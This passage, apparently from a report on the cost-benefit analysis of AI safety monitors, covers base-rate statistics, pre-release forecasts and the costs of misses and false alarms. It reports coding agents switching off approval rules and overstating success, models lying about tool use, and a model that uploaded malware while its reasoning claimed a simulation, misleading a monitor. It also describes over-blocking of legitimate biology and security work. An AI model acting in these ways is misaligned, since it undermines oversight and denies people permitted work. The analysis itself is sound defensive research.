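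A decision curve also takes the base rate from the data unless the analyst changes it. That is reasonable when the patients in a study resemble those the doctor will see, but most benchmarks for monitors contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic. If half the sessions were harmful, Strict would look better than Light unless a false alarm were more than 67 times as bad as a miss. At 15 harmful sessions per million, Strict is better only if a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 5 per million, only if it is more than 3,000 times as bad.

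## Estimating how often the harmful behaviour occurs

At the average costs in the Light and Strict example, Strict has the higher net benefit if more than 10.5 sessions per million are harmful, and Light does if fewer are. The developer's two possible values, 5 and 15 per million, are on either side of that threshold. To narrow them down, the developer has to count the harmful sessions in a sample of real ones. This is difficult because even a large sample may contain none, and because the person or model doing the counting makes mistakes.

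### From a count to a distribution

Suppose a developer checks *N* sessions and finds *K* harmful ones. The obvious estimate of the rate is *K*/*N*, but it doesn't show how far off it might be, and it is zero whenever *K* is zero. Statisticians therefore start with a distribution describing what they believed about the rate beforehand (the prior) and update it with the count to get a new distribution (the posterior).

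For a share, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *K* and *b* + *N* − *K*, and its mean is

(*a* + *K*) / (*a* + *b* + *N*).

The prior works as if the developer had already seen *a* harmful sessions and *b* harmless ones. When the rate is tiny, a gamma prior gives almost the same answer with simpler arithmetic. With shape *a* and rate *b*, it works as if the developer had already seen *a* harmful sessions among *b* in total, and the posterior mean is (*a* + *K*) / (*b* + *N*).

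The two values in the example have a mean of 10 per million and a standard deviation of 5. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a shape of 4 and a rate of 400,000 sessions. The developer is therefore about as uncertain as someone whose only evidence is 4 harmful sessions in 400,000. The gamma distribution also allows for rates below 5 and above 15 per million, with 95% of the probability between 2.7 and 22. If the developer then checked another 200,000 sessions and found no harmful ones, the mean would fall from 10 to 6.7 per million (4 / 600,000).

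### When the count is zero

If the base rate is *π*, the chance of finding nothing in *N* independent sessions is (1 − *π*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *π* gives the "rule of three", an upper 95% limit of about 3/*N* on the rate when no events are found.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give an equivalent figure in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A clean sample of 100,000 sessions is therefore compatible with 30 harmful sessions per million, twice the high value in the example. The developer would need 600,000 clean sessions to lower this limit to 5 per million.

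The upper limit shouldn't go into the net-benefit formula as if it were the base rate, because it is close to the worst case that the data allow. When the inputs are independent, the expected net benefit depends on the mean of the distribution. After a count of zero, that mean depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Mean after 0 in 90,000 | Upper 95% limit | Mean after 0 in 1,000,000 | Upper 95% limit |
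|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*a* = *b* = 1) | 11.1 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys (*a* = *b* = ½) | 5.6 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Like 4 harmful in 400,000 | 8.2 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

All rates are per million sessions. After 90,000 clean sessions, a developer who started from the uniform prior would choose Strict, while one with the same data and costs who started from the Jeffreys prior would choose Light. After a million clean sessions, a developer would choose Light under any of the three priors.

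The Jeffreys prior is a standard default. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* so that a count of zero would never become a forecast of exactly zero. They preferred it to the uniform prior because it adds half as many imaginary cases. The choice makes little difference when there are dozens of real cases. But neither prior describes what anyone believes about a rare harm. The uniform prior implies a 99.9% chance that more than one session in 1,000 is harmful, and the Jeffreys prior implies a 98% chance. A developer with any relevant history, such as the previous model's rate, should use that to build the prior.

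### How false hits swamp a rare rate

For large samples, sessions are usually classified as harmful or harmless by a grader, a language model with written instructions for recognising the behaviour. Suppose a grader flags 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000. That false positive rate is very low by ordinary standards, but if 10 sessions per million are harmful, the grader will flag about 100 harmless sessions per million and only 8 harmful ones.

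The grader's total also changes little when the true rate changes. If the rate tripled from 5 to 15 per million, the total would rise from 104 to 112, or by about 8%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard fix is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If *q* is the share of sessions that the grader marks, *g* is its catch rate and *e* is its false-hit rate, then

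*π* = (*q* − *e*) / (*g* − *e*).

With the numbers above, this is (108 − 100) / 0.8 per million, which gives back the true rate of 10. (The *e* in the denominator is too small to matter.) But the answer depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the false-hit rate were really 95 per million, the same 108 marks would imply a base rate of about 16, and if it were 105, about 4. At 110 the formula gives an impossible negative rate.

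The developer would need about 15 million sessions known to be harmless to measure the false-hit rate to within 5 per million. Even if the developer knew that rate exactly, chance variation in a sample of a million sessions would leave a margin of about 25 per million either way in the estimate. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors as often on live traffic as on its test data. A Bayesian version, with priors on *π*, *g* and *e*, avoids negative rates, but at rates this low the result mostly reflects the prior on *e*.

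Rereading the flagged sessions works much better. There are only 108 per million, so at two minutes each the review takes under four hours. If careful reviewers remove all the false positives, 8 confirmed cases remain. Dividing 8 by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 10 cases per million sessions, with a 95% range of about 4 to 20.

This doesn't help with the cases the grader missed. If the grader's catch rate were 40% instead of 80%, the same 8 confirmed cases would mean 20 harmful sessions per million. To check the catch rate on live traffic, reviewers would have to read sessions the grader had passed, of which perhaps 2 in a million are harmful. They would need to read about 1.5 million of these to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours.

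Graders can have false-hit rates much lower than one in 10,000. Williams and colleagues' graders marked about 8 in every million replies from GPT-5.2 as extremist content. That figure includes any false hits, so the false-hit rate for that category was probably no higher than about 8 per million.

### Forecasting rates before release

A new model has no live traffic to sample. Hand-written tests are a poor substitute, partly because the people who write them choose prompts likely to elicit harmful behaviour. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

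In June 2026, OpenAI published their alternative, deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders check these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share they mark is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The researchers then test the forecast by having the same graders check the new model's real replies. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

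The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The main test covered 20 categories of behaviour for GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers froze their forecasts for this test after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

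Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were correct in 7.

The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 17 cases per million replies, but the real figure was 352, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments. When they removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

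A method that needs far fewer resources did about as well as the simulation overall. It assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It had a small advantage in the frozen forecasts at first, but this wasn't statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers corrected a mistyped rate for the previous model.

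The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed. It was more accurate than using the previous model's rate as the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. For lying about tools, the new model's rate was 2,068 per million replies. The simulation predicted 1,982, and the previous model's rate was 650. For fabricated facts, the new rate was 3,223, and the previous rate of 2,677 was much closer than the simulation's prediction of 1,272. A sensible forecaster would start from the previous rate and move further away from it when the simulation shows a large change.

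Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so if the graders missed half the cases both times, the forecast would still look accurate. The comparison tests whether the simulation predicts the rate the graders report, which could differ from the true rate.

### From a forecast to a distribution

A developer who uses such a forecast needs a distribution around it, and sampling error is only a small part of the uncertainty. A category with 70 cases in 700,000 replies has a sampling error of about 23% either way. But in the 27 comparisons that Williams and colleagues give for disallowed content, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, and in four cases by a factor of more than three. Rates also varied a lot from week to week under the same model, though OpenAI was adjusting the system at the time. A posterior that treats the rate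 as fixed will therefore be much too narrow for a monitor that has to run for months.

Errors that are symmetric as ratios also raise the mean. If a forecast of 10 per million could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true rate could be 2 or 50, and the midpoint between those is 26. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, with 95% of errors within a factor of five, the mean is about 14. At the average costs, this increase changes the choice from Light to Strict.

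In the GPT-5.4 results, all five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, and no overestimate was larger than a factor of 1.5. The real rate was on average 2.4 times the forecast, or 1.5 times excluding calculator hacking. These results cover only one release, and most of the categories are much more common than the harm in the example, so a developer shouldn't multiply every forecast by 2.4. But taking the forecast as the mean would probably understate the value of a monitor.

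The OpenAI rates are also per reply, so they have to be converted to rates per session, as do false-alarm rates per step. If 10 in every million replies are harmful, up to about 100 in every million ten-reply sessions will contain a harmful reply, and fewer will if the harmful replies cluster in a few conversations.

### Estimates from public conversations

An outside auditor, or a company launching its first product, has no logs to replay. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They took about 100,000 of these, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic across 19 categories.

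For the three most recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. The errors varied widely, though, with 95% of forecasts across all five models falling within a factor of about 11. If the logarithms of these errors also follow a bell curve, a forecast of 10 per million implies a mean rate of about 21 per million.

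In six categories related to agentic work, where the model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An auditor can't learn much from WildChat about the base rate for a coding agent.

Replaying an agent's work is hard even with private logs, because the tools must respond to actions the new model takes that the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Given access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, it imitated them well enough that another model could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. This suggests that forecasts for agents could improve.

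### What live monitoring has found

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a language model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff testing the system. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

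If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, there were 11 to 50 moderate alerts per million sessions. By the rule of three, the upper limit for top-severity alerts is at most 0.15 per million sessions. The limit for top-severity events is higher if the monitor misses some of them. If it catches a share *s*, the limit is 3 / (*N* × *s*), where *N* is the number of sessions, so a monitor that catches one in ten events raises the limit tenfold. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

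Other researchers found a far higher rate of misbehaviour when they used language models to judge about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent evading review, for example by switching off a rule that required approval before merging code. Another 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and the two groups may overlap. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. The formulas for beta posteriors and zero counts assume independent sessions, so they would make the evasion rate look more certain than it is.

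According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations with its models. About 50,000 people had taken part in roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model scan every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

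This is good evidence that such misuse was very rare among the contractors, but the evidence is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given them an excuse for asking dangerous questions. A check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found no misuse, but at the 95% confidence limit, about 35 of the 378 could still contain it.

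### Why the measured rates differ so much

The rates cover a range of more than a million to one:

| What was counted | Where | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe evasion of review | Public coding-agent sessions | 19,000 |
| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT replies | 3,223 |
| Self-harm content, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT replies | 37 |
| Moderate-severity alerts | OpenAI's internal coding sessions | 11 to 50 |
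| High-risk biology flags | Anthropic contractor exchanges | 9 |
| The same, without staff and red-teaming | Anthropic contractor exchanges | 0.5 |
| Attacks on real outside systems | Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | 0.015 |

Much of the range comes from differences in definition. The first and fourth rows both concern coding agents that work around restrictions, but the first rate is about 400 to 1,700 times the fourth. In the public sessions, "severe" includes merging unreviewed code into the main version of a project, which wouldn't necessarily trigger an alert at OpenAI. The judges also looked for two specific behaviours, while OpenAI's monitor had to pick out cases worth a person's time. The models and users differed too, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave better.

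The estimated rate depends just as much on which transcripts are searched. The last row comes from Anthropic's investigation of incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were misconfigured. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 43 runs per million. It later found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is seven runs, or 0.015 per million. The rate is almost 3,000 times as high in the narrower group.

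Both figures are correct for their own population. The first is the starting point for a developer who wants to monitor only security exercises, and the second for one who wants a single monitor for everything. At the costs in the example, Strict would be the better choice for the exercises, while Light would not cover its running cost across all 481 million transcripts. A developer who knows where the harm is concentrated may therefore do better to run a monitor only there.

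### What the flags leave out

The rate of a monitor's confirmed flags requires no extra data collection, but it understates the base rate because it equals the base rate multiplied by the monitor's catch rate. Light would find 6 of every 10 harmful sessions and Strict would find 9, so a developer who switched from Light to Strict would see the measured rate of harm rise by half even if the true rate stayed the same. If the developer used Light's confirmed flags as the base rate and then applied Light's 60% catch rate in the formula, they would count the misses twice and value the monitor at little more than half its true worth.

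Dividing by the catch rate corrects this only if the catch rate holds for real attacks. In OpenAI's one independent check, Tarre reports, the monitor had flagged every incident that employees separately reported. This is reassuring, but employees are likely to notice the same conspicuous cases that a monitor does. A small number of reports would also limit what the check can show. If employees had reported ten incidents, catching all ten would show only that the catch rate was above about 74%, even if the ten were a random sample.

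Misses can also be concentrated among the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the incidents it had found. They would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning stated emphatically that everything was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's separate monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

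Flag counts can show a rate of zero because the monitor isn't running. The contractors' conversations produced no classifier flags for eleven months because an internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging. OpenAI's monitor leaves out less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic, mostly unusual setups. Out of tens of millions of sessions, that could still be tens of thousands, and there is no reason to assume they are typical.

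### Rare, grave failures

The behaviours that are easiest to count are common and fairly mild, while a monitor's value may come mostly from harms that nobody has seen yet. Sheahan and Carroll found some evidence that the common behaviours predict the unseen harms. They ranked models by how often a grader found any problem in their replies to WildChat prompts, and compared this with a ranking by scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception and undermining oversight. The two rankings were almost identical for the 11 models in both sets.

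Sheahan and Carroll say this could mean that ordinary failures reveal something about a model's willingness to do serious harm, or that ordinary failures, such as being too compliant, also drive the Petri scores. They don't know which explanation is right. Even if the first is, a developer can't tell from a ranking whether the safer of two models will cause a disaster once in a million sessions or once in a billion.

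The rates of different harms can also change in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold while the rate of self-harm content fell by about a quarter. If two kinds of disallowed content can diverge like this, there is little reason to expect the rate of fabricated facts to rise and fall with the rate of attempted sabotage.

Anthropic's incidents are a more direct test. The company had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, including reckless actions and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, but its pre-release tests did not show how severe the problem was. The minor failures indicated what kind of problem to expect but gave no useful estimate of how often the serious version would occur.

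Taking more random samples is a slow way to measure how often rare failures occur. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 30 million. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour covered about 700,000 conversations and could rule out only kinds more common than about 29 per million, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times.

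One suggestion is to sample more heavily from sessions where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose the riskiest 1% of a million sessions contains 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Checking those 10,000 sessions would find 8 cases, while a random sample of the same size would probably find none. The developer would still have to estimate how many harmful sessions were in the other 990,000.

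Another approach is to estimate the share of sessions in which a dangerous situation arises and the chance that the model behaves badly when it does, then multiply the two. A developer can estimate the second by recreating the situation many times. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. If this situation arose in 10 of every million sessions, the base rate would be about 8 per million for Mythos 5 and 3 per million for the newer models. The newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated before doing harm, and in these tests they were right, so their rate in real environments could be lower. The method also covers only situations that someone has thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had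 no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

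## Estimating what misses and false alarms cost

A developer can use a base rate to estimate how many harmful sessions to expect. To calculate net benefit, the developer also needs *L*, the loss from each one, and *c*, the cost of each false alarm. In the Light and Strict example, *L* was either $4,000 or $36,000 and *c* was either $5 or $15. Developers can measure most of *c* from their own records, but much of *L* has to come from expert judgement because it depends on events outside the company.

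### What a false alarm costs

False alarms take up reviewers' time and interrupt legitimate work. They can also delay users, drive some of them away, and make reviewers less careful.

| Part of the cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer time | Time the active work on a sample of false flags |
| Blocked work | Ask users how much worse off the flag left them |
| Delay | Record the time from the flag until the user can continue |
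| Lost users | Compare people whose harmless sessions scored just above and just below the threshold |
| Careless reviewers | Put known harmful cases in the review queue |

Some figures for reviewer time come from security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) assume that an alert takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes of work, depending on its severity, and that analysts cost $59 to $101 an hour. With their mix of junior and senior staff, this comes to about $11, $34 or $83 per alert. A false alarm should cost less, because an analyst can often dismiss it after triage, which is a fifth of the work and would cost about $2, $7 or $17. The times are practitioners' estimates, since industry statistics mostly record elapsed time, including time when nobody is working on the alert.

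Blocked work is harder to price. When Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If the rate was close to 5% and most of the flags were false, there were nearly 50,000 false alarms per million sessions, about ten times as many as Strict raises. At $10 each, they would cost almost $500,000. The real cost per flag was probably lower, because a less capable model answered the flagged requests, so the loss was only the difference in value between the two models' answers.

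An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. If 5,000 people each have one harmless request blocked, most of them will be mildly annoyed, but if all 5,000 requests come from 50 biologists, those biologists may have to stop using the model for work. A developer should therefore estimate *c* separately for groups that the monitor affects heavily.

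Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. It adds that a newer classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

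Security professionals may also have to wait for access. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing, and invites professionals to apply for a programme with fewer blocks. The cost of that wait is the value of the work they can't do until Anthropic approves them. But a monitor can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have postponed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. Since launching later was an option, the developer should compare the cost of the false alarms with the cost of that delay.

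Some users leave after a false alarm. If a flag makes a user 0.5 percentage points more likely to cancel a subscription worth $200, each false alarm costs the developer $1. That figure excludes people who leave because of what they hear about the monitor. Fortune (2026) reported a strong backlash from open-source researchers and AI safety experts over Fable 5's safeguards on AI development work, which were originally invisible to users. Anthropic apologised and made them visible. A loss of trust like this doesn't rise in proportion to the number of flags, so it should go into the calculation as a fixed cost of the configuration.

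### Alert fatigue and running costs

Alert fatigue is the tendency of reviewers to become careless when most alerts are false. Casoria and colleagues note that earlier research identified it as an unresolved problem in security operations. In their own model of analysts who use AI assistants, they assume that the analysts notice every wrong answer. The model has a separate term for unnoticed mistakes, but they set it to zero in their simulations.

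Reviewer fatigue reduces *r*, the share of the loss that the response averts. Strict sends reviewers about 5,000 false alarms for every 9 real cases. If fatigue makes them dismiss one real case in ten, the expected loss averted falls by $18,000 per million sessions, the same as adding $3.60 to *c*, the cost of each false alarm. The developer should adjust only *r* or only *c*, because adjusting both would count the loss twice.

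To measure fatigue, a developer can mix transcripts known to be harmful into the queue and count how many the reviewers dismiss. These test cases have to be rare, because if they make up a tenth of the queue, reviewers will find harmful sessions much more often than usual and will probably pay more attention.

Running costs should stay out of *c*, because the developer pays them on every session. Strict costs $20,000 per million sessions to run, or $4 per false alarm. Raising the threshold to halve the number of false alarms would not reduce the $20,000, because the monitor would still have to read every session. But if the developer added the $4 to *c*, the higher threshold would appear to save $10,000 in computing.

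### Splitting up the cost of a miss

Harmful sessions don't always lead to harm, since an attacker may get useful instructions and still fail. The value of a catch is therefore easier to estimate in three parts:

value of a catch = *p* × *H* × *r*,

where *p* is the chance that the session would lead to harm, *H* is the size of the harm if it does, and *r* is the share that a flag averts. The loss *L* is *p* × *H*.

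Suppose a user asks for help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. If 20% of such attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the expected loss *L* is $20,000. If the monitor blocks the request, the attacker may turn to other tools and succeed 5% of the time. Blocking the request then averts three quarters of the expected loss, so a catch is worth $15,000.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) splits up cyber risk in a similar way. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm attackers would do without AI. For the chance of success, it uses a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of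 10, and earlier models never completed it. Because the samples are small, 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%.

An attack's success rate in a simulated network may also differ from its rate against a real victim. Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each step of a ransomware attack and got a success rate of about 8%. A developer who used the simulation's 60% would value a catch about seven times as highly as a developer who used 8%.

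Evidence on the size of the harm is also uneven. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound. They use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The worldwide estimate includes spending on defence, most of which a company would still pay if a monitor stopped one attack, so dividing the estimate by the number of attacks would overstate *H*.

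### Why incident records don't settle it

There are few records of harm from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the shortage of data on harm directly linked to AI systems makes risk models hard to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that incidents of misuse and crime are rising rapidly, but that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

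The existing records are also a biased sample. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers publish very little, and usually only about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice.

Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks succeed, and that victims report half of the successes but only 5% of the failures. The success rate among reported attacks would then be about 53%, instead of the true 10%. Monitors make damage even harder to estimate, because nobody finds out how much a blocked attack would have done.

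### Asking experts

When data are scarce, health economists use structured expert elicitation, which follows a protocol set in advance to turn experts' knowledge of a quantity into a probability distribution. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compared five such protocols for an ISPOR task force. They suggest which might suit different circumstances but don't prescribe one.

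The organiser first chooses several experts with a suitable range of knowledge. Soares and colleagues say very little is known about what makes a good expert, beyond having few conflicts of interest. The engineers who built a monitor know a lot about its errors, but they may want it to look worthwhile. A panel on the cost of a miss should therefore include outsiders, such as people who respond to cyberattacks or insure against them.

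The organiser then gives the experts the existing evidence and some training in probability. Each expert provides a distribution instead of a single number, often by naming values at particular quantiles. For the average cost of a successful attack, an expert might name a low value, a median and a high value, with a 5% chance that the true average is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Experts give the low and high values first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Experts can also divide the range into intervals and distribute chips among them, which may be easier for people with less statistical training.

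The question has to make clear that experts should estimate the average loss per attack, because the net-benefit formula uses that average. One attack may cost $1,000 and the next $10 million, so an expert's range for the next attack should be very wide. The expert may know the average much more precisely.

Some protocols also test the experts with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts whose answers to these questions are accurate and informative. For example, researchers who wanted forecasts of antibiotic resistance first asked experts about ten past resistance rates. If only five of an expert's ten 90% ranges contain the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tests.

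A developer could base calibration questions on past incidents or insurance claims, but such questions are much harder to write for a kind of harm that has never happened. Soares and colleagues also warn that this weighting may give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased.

Finally, the organiser combines the answers, either by having the experts agree on one distribution or by averaging their separate distributions. The method matters a lot for value-of-information analysis. Suppose one expert thinks a miss costs $4,000 and another thinks it costs $36,000. If they compromise on $20,000, Light looks slightly better and there seems to be nothing more to learn about the cost. If the developer instead keeps both answers and treats them as equally likely, finding out which expert is right could change the developer's choice, because Light is better by $51,000 at the low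 cost and Strict is better by $45,000 at the high cost. Soares and colleagues advise that consensus methods may be less suitable for deciding on further research, because they can hide this kind of disagreement.

### What AI risk models have found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues used elicitation to model nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so their figures are closer to the loss without a monitor than to the loss with one.

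Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because the work was time-consuming. Even one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again.

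The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The distribution of total risk was also very skewed, with a mean above the middle half of the estimates. A developer who used the median instead of the mean would therefore seriously underestimate the cost of a miss.

For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they compared it with the human panel, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a developer who used only the simulated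 experts would probably estimate a lower cost, with a narrower range.

Murray and colleagues sensibly recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Still, the disagreement suggests that a developer's range for *L* should probably span at least a factor of ten.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They chose most of the inputs themselves and didn't calculate a range. The result is proportional to their $500 billion estimate of existing harm, so uncertainty in that figure alone could put the result anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too weak to support an estimate.

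In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds about 24 types of AI risk. The experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming current practices continue. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts may disagree far more. To turn the result into a cost per miss, a developer would also have to estimate how much one missed session adds to the chance of catastrophe, which the survey didn't cover.

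### Whose losses, and at what price

A developer also has to decide whose losses to count. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore undervalue its monitors. If a miss causes $20,000 of harm but costs the developer only $2,000, Light has a net benefit of $5,000 to the developer and Strict has a net loss of $52,000. Others also bear much of the loss when false alarms block research, including the researchers and the people their work would have helped.

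Adding deaths to financial losses requires an exchange rate, and published figures imply very different rates. Anterola and colleagues cite California's SB-53, an AI safety law that defines catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If those two outcomes are equally bad, each person killed or seriously injured is equivalent to $20 million in damage. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale puts more than a million deaths in the same category as more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death. These figures may not have been meant as exchange rates, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not match across types of harm.

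The difference could easily change the choice of monitor. If each miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, a miss costs $100 at the lower rate, which makes having no monitor best, and $20,000 at the higher rate, which makes Light best.

Economists often use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Anterola and colleagues use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars.

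Health payers usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in health that people consider half as good. A payer's cost-per-QALY threshold is the most it will normally pay for one extra QALY. At an illustrative threshold of $50,000, a treatment that adds 0.2 QALYs is worth up to $10,000, and a death that takes away 40 years of full health would count as a loss of $2 million.

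One justification for such a threshold is that a health system has a limited budget, so money spent on one treatment can't pay for another. Researchers have used expert elicitation to help estimate how much health Britain's National Health Service loses in this way. But an AI developer that saves money by switching off a monitor doesn't have to spend it on anyone's health. The developer can use QALYs to measure harm, but it needs a separate reason for choosing a price for them.

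### The objection to pricing a catastrophe

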